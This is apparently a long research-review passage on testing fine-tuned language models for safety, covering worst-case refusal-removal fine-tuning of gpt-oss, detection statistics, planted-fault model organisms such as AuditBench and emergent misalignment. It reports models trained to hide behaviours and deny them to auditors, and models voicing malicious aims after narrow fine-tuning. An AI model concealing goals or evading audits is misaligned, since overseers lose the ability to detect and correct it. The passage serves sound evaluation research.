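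Developers can't search the whole of A, but they can act as an attacker and see how dangerous they can make a model. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model it released in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of an open release should cover the changes a malicious party could feasibly make.

For the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. In that role, they trained one version to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. They kept all the versions private.

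The first step was easy. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

The biology results depended heavily on which version of the model was tested. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while the version trained for biology beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%. Testing only the released model would have shown that it refused, but not how well it could answer. Even the version trained for biology scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

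Wallace and colleagues judged whether the biology version of gpt-oss was dangerous by comparing it with o3, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service. OpenAI had already decided that o3 was below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. The two models scored about the same on average across four further tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio.

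The hacking version barely improved on the original gpt-oss. Its scores on professional-level security puzzles were slightly higher, though chance could explain the difference, and still below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it had hints. The original had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after this training. The comparison with other open models also influenced the decision to release it. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well.

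The finding is reassuring but limited. Playing the attacker gives only a lower bound on the maximum, since a real attacker might find a better method. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple, and that they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also warn against relying too much on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

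Few other developers have published such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified none for any other frontier open model. Thinking Machines has since reported one for its 2026 models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company says that versions trained to comply with harmful requests gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models could provide.

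In their framework, written for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues call worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. They would allow full release only if the risk is acceptable for both the original model and modified versions.

### The case against worst-case testing

Tests of this kind are expensive. OpenAI used its own training systems and data that specialists had to assemble, which few other organisations could match. Removing a model's refusals and then testing it is cheaper, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) offers software for this. But a developer who does only this will learn little about what a well-funded attacker could add. Tse and colleagues accept simpler evaluations for models well below the frontier, partly because an attacker would have better models to start from.

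Another objection is that nobody may deploy the corrupted model. The retailer won't train its shop assistant to design pathogens, so a study of what criminals could do with the same original model is of little use in deciding whether the retailer's own model is safe to put on its website. This objection is much weaker for a company about to publish weights, because it can't know who will download them.

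A worst-case test can also leave ordinary degradation unmeasured, because it starts by removing the model's refusals and so can't show how many would have survived normal use. After harmful training, Zhang and colleagues' three models were within about three percentage points of one another, and an evaluator would have called them equally fragile. Harmless training on database queries, however, raised the rate by 27 points for Llama, 15 for Qwen and 11 for Mistral. A developer choosing a model to fine-tune for honest purposes would need the results from the harmless training.

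Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than refusals on other subjects. Worst-case tests usually concentrate on biology and hacking, where the potential harm is greatest, so a model that had become much more willing to help fraudsters could still do well on them.

Testing for rare malicious customers can also block honest ones. If one model in 2,000 were harmful (an invented figure), a test that caught every harmful model and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 5 harmful models and about 100 sound ones among 10,000. It would block about 20 honest customers for each malicious one. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that a model had failed the company's checks although an earlier one, trained on the same data with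 the same settings, had passed. The data only concerned planning how to analyse data. OpenAI replied that it had issued an update to stop this from happening again.

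## The case for testing the evaluation on a range of planted faults

To choose between two new tests, the provider in the example needed to know what share of faulty models each would catch. The figures used, 80% and 20%, were assumptions, and few real evaluators could do better for their own tests. They could measure these shares by planting faults of many sizes in copies of a model and counting how many copies the evaluation flags, instead of deciding in advance which size to target.

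Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model they have deliberately given a fault, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study to learn about other animals. Unlike a typical mutant in software testing, a model organism can have a fault of any size.

### What a pass rate leaves out

Suppose a fine-tuning service evaluates 10,000 customer models and 97% of them pass. The pass rate alone doesn't show how many of the passing models are faulty. Let π be the share of all the models that are faulty, s the evaluation's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. The share of models that fail is πs + (1 − π)f. If that share is 3% and f is 1%, then π = 0.02 / (s − 0.01), and the result depends heavily on s:

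| Sensitivity | Faulty models among the 10,000 | Faulty models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 225 | 22 |
| 50% | 408 | 204 |
| 10% | 2,222 | 2,000 |

So the same pass rate could mean that the service has released 22 faulty models or 2,000.

"A 97% pass rate" can also mean that a single model gave acceptable answers to 97% of the test prompts. If the judge is accurate, this figure estimates how the model behaves on similar prompts, even when the evaluation's sensitivity is unknown. It doesn't measure behavior on other prompts, and a model with a backdoor could get the same score as a sound one.

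People who check whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions have a similar problem. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) points out that methods that pool results over a whole dataset don't indicate how much contamination they could have detected. It concludes that readers can interpret a negative result only if they know the audit's measured power to detect contamination and the number of items it used.

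### Sensitivity curves

An evaluation may reliably catch a fault that affects half of a model's answers but miss the same fault when it affects one in a hundred. To find out how common a fault must be before the evaluation detects it, the evaluator picks one kind, such as agreeing with customers who are wrong, and trains copies of the model to show it at different rates, such as in 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of relevant conversations. The evaluator then runs the evaluation on every copy and plots the share of copies it flags against the rate of the fault.

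At zero intensity, where the copies have trained only on clean data, the height of the curve is the false positive rate. The detection threshold is the lowest intensity at which the evaluation flags some agreed share of the copies, say 80%. If the curve stays near the false positive rate throughout, the evaluation can't detect that kind of fault at any intensity the evaluator tried. Each kind of fault needs its own curve. Humbatova and colleagues' mutation score reduces a similar range of intensities to one number. This is convenient for comparing test sets but doesn't show which kinds of fault they miss.

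In a very simple case, the curve follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model has the same probability of giving a harmful answer to each test prompt, independently, and the evaluation has 330 prompts, as HEx-PHI does. Consider two rules: under the first, a model fails if it gives any harmful answer, and under the second, it fails only if more than 1% of its answers are harmful, which means at least four.

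| Harmful-answer rate | Chance of failing under "any harmful answer" | Chance of failing under "more than 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 28% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 81% | 9% |
| 1% | 96% | 42% |
| 2% | 99.9% | 90% |

The 80% detection threshold is about 0.5% with the stricter rule and between 1% and 2% with the more lenient one. With the lenient rule, however, a couple of mistakes by the judge will no longer fail a sound model.

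For a real fault, the evaluator can't work out the harmful-answer rate from the training data and has to train many copies. If the evaluation flags 16 of 20 copies at a given intensity, the true detection rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Testing five kinds of fault at five intensities, with 20 copies for each combination, would take 500 fine-tuning runs.

Training one copy with a severe fault and then weakening it may take less compute than training several copies. If the model has a LoRA adapter, the evaluator can weaken the fault by replacing W₀ + BA with W₀ + qBA, where q is between 0 and 1. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, used this scaling to make faulty models more realistic rather than to draw curves. One of their models recommended aggressive treatment whenever the patient was young. The fault was about as frequent at q =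 0.8 as at full strength, and fell below their minimum frequency only when q was 0.6 or less. An evaluator who used q to set the intensity would therefore have to measure the behaviour at each setting. Because the weakened copies would all come from one training run, they also wouldn't show how much the result depends on the random seed.

### How many prompts a rare fault needs

If a fault appears in a share p of conversations, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs this to be no more than 0.05, which gives

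n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Share of conversations with the fault | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% (the retailer's battery fault) | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, an evaluator needs about 3/p prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Conversely, an evaluator who sees no failures in n prompts can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That limit is 0.9% for HEx-PHI's 330 prompts and 0.16% for the 1,840 prompts that Vishnubhotla and colleagues assembled. A model that passed the longer test without a failure could still give about 160 harmful answers a month if it received 100,000 such requests in that time.

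The formula assumes that the evaluator draws prompts at random from the conversations the model will have, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Benchmarks rarely meet either condition. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each of 44 categories, and a model that helps with one request in a category is probably more likely to help with the next. In the extreme case, where ten rewordings of each request always pass or fail together, 3,000 prompts give no more information than 300.

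It also assumes that the judge recognises every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the evaluator needs about twice as many prompts. False alarms are a bigger problem for rare faults. At the 8% false-alarm rate in Moshood and colleagues' experiment, 2,995 prompts would produce about 240 false alarms and about three real failures for a fault with a rate of 0.1%.

Calculated sample sizes can be too small for other reasons. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* used a different formula to predict from a trial run how many items an audit would need. In all nine settings where the trial run met the paper's conditions, the formula predicted only 54% to 86% of the number needed. The trial run was still a good guide to how well the audit would perform, so the error came from the formula's approximation. This is a reason to check detection by experiment even where a formula exists.

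Random sampling is a slow way to find a fault that someone already suspects. The retailer doesn't need 5,990 conversations to find the battery fault if it asks directly about swollen batteries. But the evaluator still needs large samples of ordinary conversations to find faults that nobody has thought of.

### Noise from training, settings and judges

More prompts give a more precise estimate of one model's failure rate, but the rate varies with randomness in training and with settings the evaluator chooses. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless datasets of instructions and answers. They trained each combination with five random seeds, saved a checkpoint after each epoch, and tested the resulting models on SORRY-Bench's 440 basic prompts.

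In the most extreme case, five Llama models with 1 billion weights, trained on the same data with the same settings but different seeds, complied with between 73% and 82% of the harmful requests, a difference of about 40 prompts. That spread suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. With that much variation, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would need about 50 sound models and 50 faulty ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a fault that raised the rate by 2 points. Detecting a rise of 4 points would take about 13 of each. Pairing models by seed, as Jahan and colleagues did, lowers these numbers if the seed affects both members of a pair in the same way.

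Scores changed even when Fraser and colleagues reran the benchmark on the same model, and the changes were generally larger for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When they asked one fine-tuned Llama model twice for an insult aimed at Asian students, it scolded the user the first time and wrote the insult the second time.

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmful-answer rate of the fine-tuned Llama models but had no clear effect on Mistral. An evaluator who tests only at temperature 0 may therefore underestimate how often users will see harmful answers.

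Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed elevated as training continued, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who used four models and five datasets, found that it generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. Only the smallest Llama model became more harmful on average. So a sensitivity curve from planted-fault models trained for one epoch may not apply to a product trained for five.

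Changing the benchmark can even reverse the conclusion. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on school mathematics, it was less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on another set of prompts, BeaverTails-Intent. They also compared two judges, one that detects harmful content and one that detects compliance with the request. For the smallest Llama model, trained on general instructions, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose. Both results could be correct, since a model can comply with a dangerous-sounding request by giving a harmless answer.

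Judges' errors are particularly dangerous when the evaluator has planted a fault, because the evaluation may flag the model for the wrong reason. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues' small Qwen model began answering in single letters, for example, its harmful-answer rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, probably in large part because Llama Guard misjudged the answers. If planting a fault had also damaged the model's ability to converse in this way, an evaluator might have credited the benchmark with detecting the fault. Testing a sound model trained on clean data in the same format would reveal the mistake, because the benchmark would flag that model too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend reporting perplexity alongside safety scores, as a warning that the answers may be incoherent.

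Replacing the fixed list of prompts with an AI agent that questions the model doesn't remove the noise. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the measured rate of misbehaviour varied greatly with the combination of auditor and model. In one case, auditors based on GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 produced very different estimates of how often DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with harmful requests. A sensitivity curve therefore applies only to the prompts, judge, settings and auditor used to measure it, and an evaluator who changes any of these needs to measure the curve again.

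### The same fault, trained in different ways

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours, using 14 behaviours in all. For example, one model flatters every user, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents describing a fictional AI system that had it. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confessions, they made 56 models.

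An AI agent then questioned each model, with various extra tools, and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. Averaged across the tools, the agent guessed correctly in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training, it guessed correctly in only 22.2% of runs. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

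The choice of tool also depended on the training method. The best tool overall used a second language model to write varied passages for the suspect model to continue. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group, but on the hardest group no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An evaluator who had planted faults only by the document method would have greatly overestimated what the tool could do.

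Some behaviours were also much easier to find than others. Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 60 of 64 runs at identifying a model that withheld information to protect animals, but in only 17 of 64 at identifying one that deferred to users who were wrong.

However, *AuditBench* can't provide a complete sensitivity curve. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. The researchers also didn't make the behaviours equally strong across training methods, which could explain some of the difference between 51.3% and 22.2%.

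In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small open models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in discussions of military matters. They used seven training methods for each quirk and controlled for intensity by adjusting the amount of data and the learning rate until the models showed the quirk about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks from the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text.

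Large differences remained. One of their methods uses an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. This method led to the right answer 41.1% of the time for models trained directly on data about the quirk. The researchers also trained a second set of models on the first set's answers. These models showed the quirk about as often, but the method's success rate on them was 16.3%.

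The researchers also found no simple rule for making a quirk harder to detect. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data lowered the oracle's success substantially in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. But detection was often hardest when they worked the quirk into the data from the model's original training, which is closer to how a fault might arise in practice.

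These experiments tested tools that read a model's internals, so the same problem may not apply to an ordinary list of prompts. They still show that "a quirk present in 80% of relevant answers" is an incomplete description of a planted fault. Szablewski and colleagues didn't vary the intensity of any one quirk, but they suggest doing so in future work, which would give a sensitivity curve for each training method.

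### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

The main objection to this approach is that an evaluation may catch planted faults because they are artificial. The training that plants a fault can leave other marks on the model, and an evaluator may detect those marks without being able to detect the fault.

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note from June 2026, found such marks in existing model organisms, including some from *AuditBench*. In 15.2% of 18,584 responses, versions built on Qwen 3 14B and trained on the invented documents mentioned the fictional AI system or company from their training data. The team checked 300 of those responses and judged that 41% were unrelated to the prompt. A real model with a secret loyalty would be unlikely to reveal it this way.

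One of *AuditBench*'s developers replied that its main results came from the Llama models, not the Qwen ones. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of general damage was weak, because a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. But a third group reported that a tool for finding such leaks gave an auditor an average detection rate of 73% on *AuditBench*, better than any tool tested before. If that result holds, an auditor can do well on the benchmark by exploiting a weakness that real faults may not have.

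Artificial training can also make a fault harder to find. Wang and colleagues examined models that another team had trained to apply a hidden rule to decisions, such as whether to buy a car, and to answer only yes or no. These models had lost some of their ability to converse and gave no reasons for their decisions, so an auditor had less useful evidence. Retraining them with a gentler method, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, restored much of what they had lost. The models that regained the most general ability also tended to be the ones whose hidden rule became easier to find with one tool that reads a model's internals.

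They then planted three medical biases in an 8-billion-weight Llama model and had an AI agent audit 163 versions of it. One bias was to choose a low dose when the patient was Asian. Versions with this bias revealed more about it in their written reasoning and internals if they had kept more of their medical knowledge. Another bias was towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis. Among versions with that bias, those that conversed better revealed less in their internals. So an evaluator who learns that a planted-fault model is damaged can't simply adjust the measured sensitivity up or down. The correlations also don't prove that the damage caused the differences.

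Wang and colleagues propose that, before using a model organism, researchers check that it has the intended fault, has kept its general abilities, and otherwise resembles the original model in its reasoning and activations. They acknowledge that these checks are only indirect measures of realism, and that someone could train a model to score well on them without making it realistic.

How realistic a planted fault needs to be depends on what the evaluator wants to show. Francis Rhys Ward's *three types of model organism* distinguishes between worst-case models, which make the problem as hard as possible for a safety technique; natural models, which show how a failure could arise in ordinary training; and constructed models, which researchers build to have a particular property. A worst-case model doesn't need a plausible training history to show that an evaluation can fail. But an evaluator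 who wants to claim that a test catches 80% of honest developers' mistakes needs planted faults that resemble those mistakes.

The objection is weaker for fine-tuned models than for AI systems in general. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit because the behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, whereas a frontier model might develop bad behaviour more diffusely during its original training. The electronics retailer's battery fault would come from fine-tuning, and the retailer could reproduce it using the same original model, adapter settings and transcripts. The proportion of bad transcripts would still matter. In *AuditBench*, half of the training conversations in the demonstration method showed the hidden behaviour. The retailer's data contains only 20 bad transcripts in 5,000, or 0.4%, and the fault might be much easier to detect in a copy trained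 on thousands of conversations about dangerous batteries.

Nobody knows which training method best imitates the faults in future models, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models made in many different ways. Szablewski and colleagues recommend the same, and say the faults should be equally strong. An evaluation that succeeds across many training methods is less likely to depend on a side effect of one of them, though it could still depend on a side effect they all share.

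### Deciding what to plant

An evaluator who plants both small and large faults still has to choose which kinds to plant. None of *AuditBench*'s 14 behaviours is a general loss of refusals (the most common damage from harmful fine-tuning) or dangerous product advice (such as the retailer's battery fault). A tool could find all 14 and still miss both of these faults.

The people who design the evaluation can also fit it too closely to the faults they know about. If the retailer plants the battery fault and then adds ten questions about batteries, its measured sensitivity to that fault will rise to nearly 100%, but the evaluation won't be any better at finding other faults. One remedy is to have somebody else plant a second set of faults and keep them secret until the evaluation is finished. Sheshadri and colleagues used a partial version of this by tuning their tools on 12 models that covered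 six of the behaviours, leaving eight that the tools hadn't been tuned to find.

Measuring sensitivity isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget either. In the earlier calculation of harm prevented, p × h × s, planted faults can be used to estimate s, but not p, how common each kind of fault is, or h, how much harm it does. A provider that found its tests caught 90% of models with mild faults and 10% of deliberately harmful ones would know where its tests were weak, but would need p and h to decide whether improving them was worth the cost.

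## Do a careful developer's mistakes stay small?

Budd and colleagues' proof takes the competence assumption as given, and so does an evaluator who looks only for near misses. Software engineers have tested the assumption against real bugs. Experiments on language models show what can happen when the developer's mistake is in the training data.

### How far real bugs are from correct code

Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021), in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, counted the mutations that separate real bugs from their fixes. They used 397 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of Java bugs and their developers' fixes. Some fixes changed more than one file, so this gave 471 pairs of faulty and corrected files.

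For each pair, Stein and colleagues had a program search for a chain of mutations that would turn the corrected file back into the faulty one. The program compared syntax trees, which record a file's structure but not spacing or comments. At each step, it extended the chain with the lowest total of mutations already made and estimated edits remaining. In the first round, it could use only the 11 standard mutations of Pitest, a popular mutation-testing tool. The researchers then added five more, such as replacing one name in the code with another.

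The standard mutations fully recreated 14 of the 471 faulty files, each with a single mutation. The larger set fully recreated 27, using up to four mutations. For most of the other files, the larger set typically made 50% to 70% of the necessary changes, but for 97 it made no progress.

Stein and colleagues estimated the full distance for the partly recreated bugs by doubling the number of mutations found. On that estimate, 40% of bugs are within four mutations of correct code, 60% within 10 and 80% within 20. These percentages exclude the 97 files on which the search made no progress. Counting all of those as distant would lower the share within four mutations to a little under a third.

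Stein and colleagues concluded that the competent programmer hypothesis seems true, but that the usual mutations imitate real bugs poorly. They don't think the failed searches show that the bugs were complicated. Pitest can delete a function call but can't insert one, because there are far too many possible calls and places to put them. A programmer who adds one unnecessary call has made a small mistake that no standard mutation can copy.

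Stein and colleagues admit that the conclusion depends on how strictly one reads "nearly correct". Gopinath and colleagues had earlier compared bugs with their fixes in more than 4,000 open-source projects. They expected bugs to differ from the correct code by a single mutation, but most differed by much more, and they suggested that the usual understanding of the hypothesis may be wrong. Stein and colleagues reply that this reading is too strict, and that about 40% of the entries developers file as bugs are requests for improvements or other changes. Two older studies, each of a single project, also disagreed, classing about 20% and about 85% of bugs as simple.

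All of these studies measured the size of the change to the code, not the damage it did. The mutant `days >= 28` differed from the electronics retailer's returns rule by one symbol but gave nearly every customer the wrong answer. A small mistake in a competent programmer's code can therefore make the program behave very wrongly. That mutant was easy to catch, but a fine-tuned model can go wrong on subjects that its developer never thought to test.

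### A narrow fault with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model about unrelated things, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Some of its answers were plainly malicious. For example, it recommended violence as a quick way to make money and argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example.

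The model's rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. It was about 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

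Two control experiments suggested that the cause was more specific than training on code. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second result may not hold generally, because *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a later study of open models in which training on the educational version left models significantly worse than the originals.

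Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activations into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. On this account, a model learns many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers can make those answers more probable by strengthening a character who would give them, which also brings out that character's other habits.

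This would help to explain why a tiny change in the weights can be enough. If a LoRA adapter has rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the adapted layer computes

W₀x + b(a·x).

A rank-1 adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed vector, b, whatever the input x. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the adapter has only 8,192 numbers. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix, as Wang and colleagues describe. Strengthening the feature in GPT-4o also meant adding a multiple of one vector.

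Larger adapters don't necessarily make misalignment worse. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on an open model, using adapters of 18 ranks from 2 to 512. The model learned the coding task better as the rank rose, but misalignment peaked at about rank 50 and then fell. Cundy suggests that a small adapter has little room to learn a new skill and so amplifies a character the model already has. The evidence for this is thin, since only about 2% of answers were misaligned even at the peak, and most of those came from two questions.

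### How much bad data it takes

A careful developer might mistakenly let some bad answers into a mostly sound dataset, but would not train a model on 6,000 answers that were all bad.

Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 75% of the examples were insecure code, but 25% was enough when the bad examples were subtly wrong health advice.

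Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on the same model, in which wrong answers about code, finance, health or law made up 10% to 90% of the data. Bad code had no effect on the model's moral alignment at any proportion. In the other subjects, clear effects appeared only when more than about three-quarters of the examples were wrong. They end by warning that even 10% is dangerous, but their measurements of alignment don't support this.

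The two studies disagree about health advice. One possible reason is that Ouyang and colleagues tested their models at temperature 0, so they would have missed harmful answers that a model gives only occasionally.

Neither result proves that a smaller share of bad data is harmless. Wang and colleagues found that when 5% of the data was bad, the misalignment score was still zero, but the feature linked to dubious characters was already substantially more active. Training had moved the model towards the fault before the researchers' questions could reveal it.

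Good data can also reverse the effect quickly. After Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model for 35 more steps on secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice, though unrelated to programming, reduced the rate to 0.5%. So a developer whose dataset ends with sound examples might remove the broad misalignment without knowing it was there.

The retailer's 20 battery transcripts are 0.4% of its data, far below any share that produced broad misalignment in these experiments. The outdated returns policy affects 30% of the data, which is more than the 25% at which bad health advice produced broad misalignment. But a model is less likely to associate a malicious character with promising a customer two extra days to return a kettle than with giving dangerous medical advice. It is more plausible that the retailer's model makes the two mistakes in its data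 but otherwise behaves well.

### Replications on other models

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how general the original result was. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A model trained on secure code wrote that the speaker ended the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker took a gun and went looking for the other person.

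They trained each version with two random seeds and counted a model as emergently misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. Only 2 of the 12 models met this standard with both seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1's average score fell by 3.1 points with one seed and 4.4 with the other, and Qwen3-235B's fell by about one point with each. Both models have more than 200 billion weights. Three other models met the standard with one seed, and seven met it with neither.

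The misalignment also came late. Schreiber and Goldstein compared checkpoints and found that models had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task before their general behaviour got measurably worse. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, a developer could have stopped early and kept at least 90% of the skill with no detectable misalignment. OpenAI's service didn't provide intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to 3% of the default. That removed about three-quarters of the misalignment while reducing the skill very little.

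Schreiber and Goldstein therefore regard emergent misalignment as an avoidable result of training for too long. This is less reassuring for a developer who doesn't check general behaviour throughout training, because "too long" here means less than one full pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3.1's last safe checkpoint was at step 8 of 40, so anyone who ran a normal single epoch would have gone well past it.

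The skill that early stopping preserves is writing insecure code. For a developer who didn't know that the data was bad, this skill is the fault, and stopping early would leave almost all of it in place. Such a developer would also have no matching model trained on secure code to compare the checkpoints with, though the original model could serve as a rougher standard.

Early stopping worked much less well when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and no stopping point produced a model that had learned 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. They point out that medical advice is closer in subject to their test sentences, many of which concern harm and safety, so the tests may have partly measured the trained behaviour itself rather than a broader change.

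A later benchmark shows that a null result can depend on the test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, using 3,202 test items. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data. If a model shows a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, their measure is

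Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. A rise from 10% to 28%, for instance, gives Δ = 0.2.

Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but Δ was 0.18 on the test items for discrimination. A researcher who used only those questions would have concluded that the training had no effect outside programming.

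Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its susceptibility. This is compatible with the replication, because their largest model had 70 billion weights and Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects only above 200 billion. The two newest models were the least affected. Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, Δ was 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B. Newer models may be less susceptible, but Qwen's Δ may be low because the adapter didn't apply to much of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary with the random seed.

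### Misalignment from harmless data

In all of those experiments, the training data contained something wrong, which a careful developer might have found and removed. But Qi and colleagues showed that harmless data can weaken refusals, and other researchers have since produced misaligned behaviour from data with nothing wrong in it. Their models gave harmful answers to people who hadn't asked for anything harmful.

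In the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 5,000 exchanges that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music, colours and architecture. They then asked the model each of Betley and colleagues' eight questions 150 times. Of the 1,200 answers, 918 were coherent, and 54 of those (5.9%) were misaligned. A second model, trained on 200 factually correct answers that all involved excrement, gave 47 misaligned answers out of 1,039 coherent ones (4.5%). Another team had found a rate of 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code.

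Gupta and colleagues conclude that unusual but harmless data can produce a misalignment rate of around 5%, so a researcher who gets 5% from malicious data can't assume that the malice was responsible. They don't claim that bad taste makes a model evil, and they say their results can't distinguish between weakened safety training, a general loss of ability and a change of character. Nearly a quarter of the first model's answers failed the coherence test, which makes a loss of ability fairly plausible. The exact misalignment rate is also uncertain, since rescoring the same answers with other judges and cut-offs gave rates from 3.7% to 12.9%.

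*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an experiment that is closer to the retailer's outdated transcripts. Training a model on out-of-date names for birds unexpectedly changed the identity it adopted.

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects, confined to particular subjects. They noted that good advice in one setting can be bad in another. A farmer may reasonably choose animals by sex, but an employer shouldn't choose staff that way. For each of three such pairs of settings, they wrote 1,000 training examples that were appropriate in one setting, fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and tested each model on the other setting.

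| Training data (all appropriate) | Tested on | Misaligned before | Misaligned after | After, on the eight general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% | 0–1.8% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% | 0.3–0.8% |
| Descriptions of risky acts, such as animals leaping off cliffs | Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% | 0.8–2.0% |

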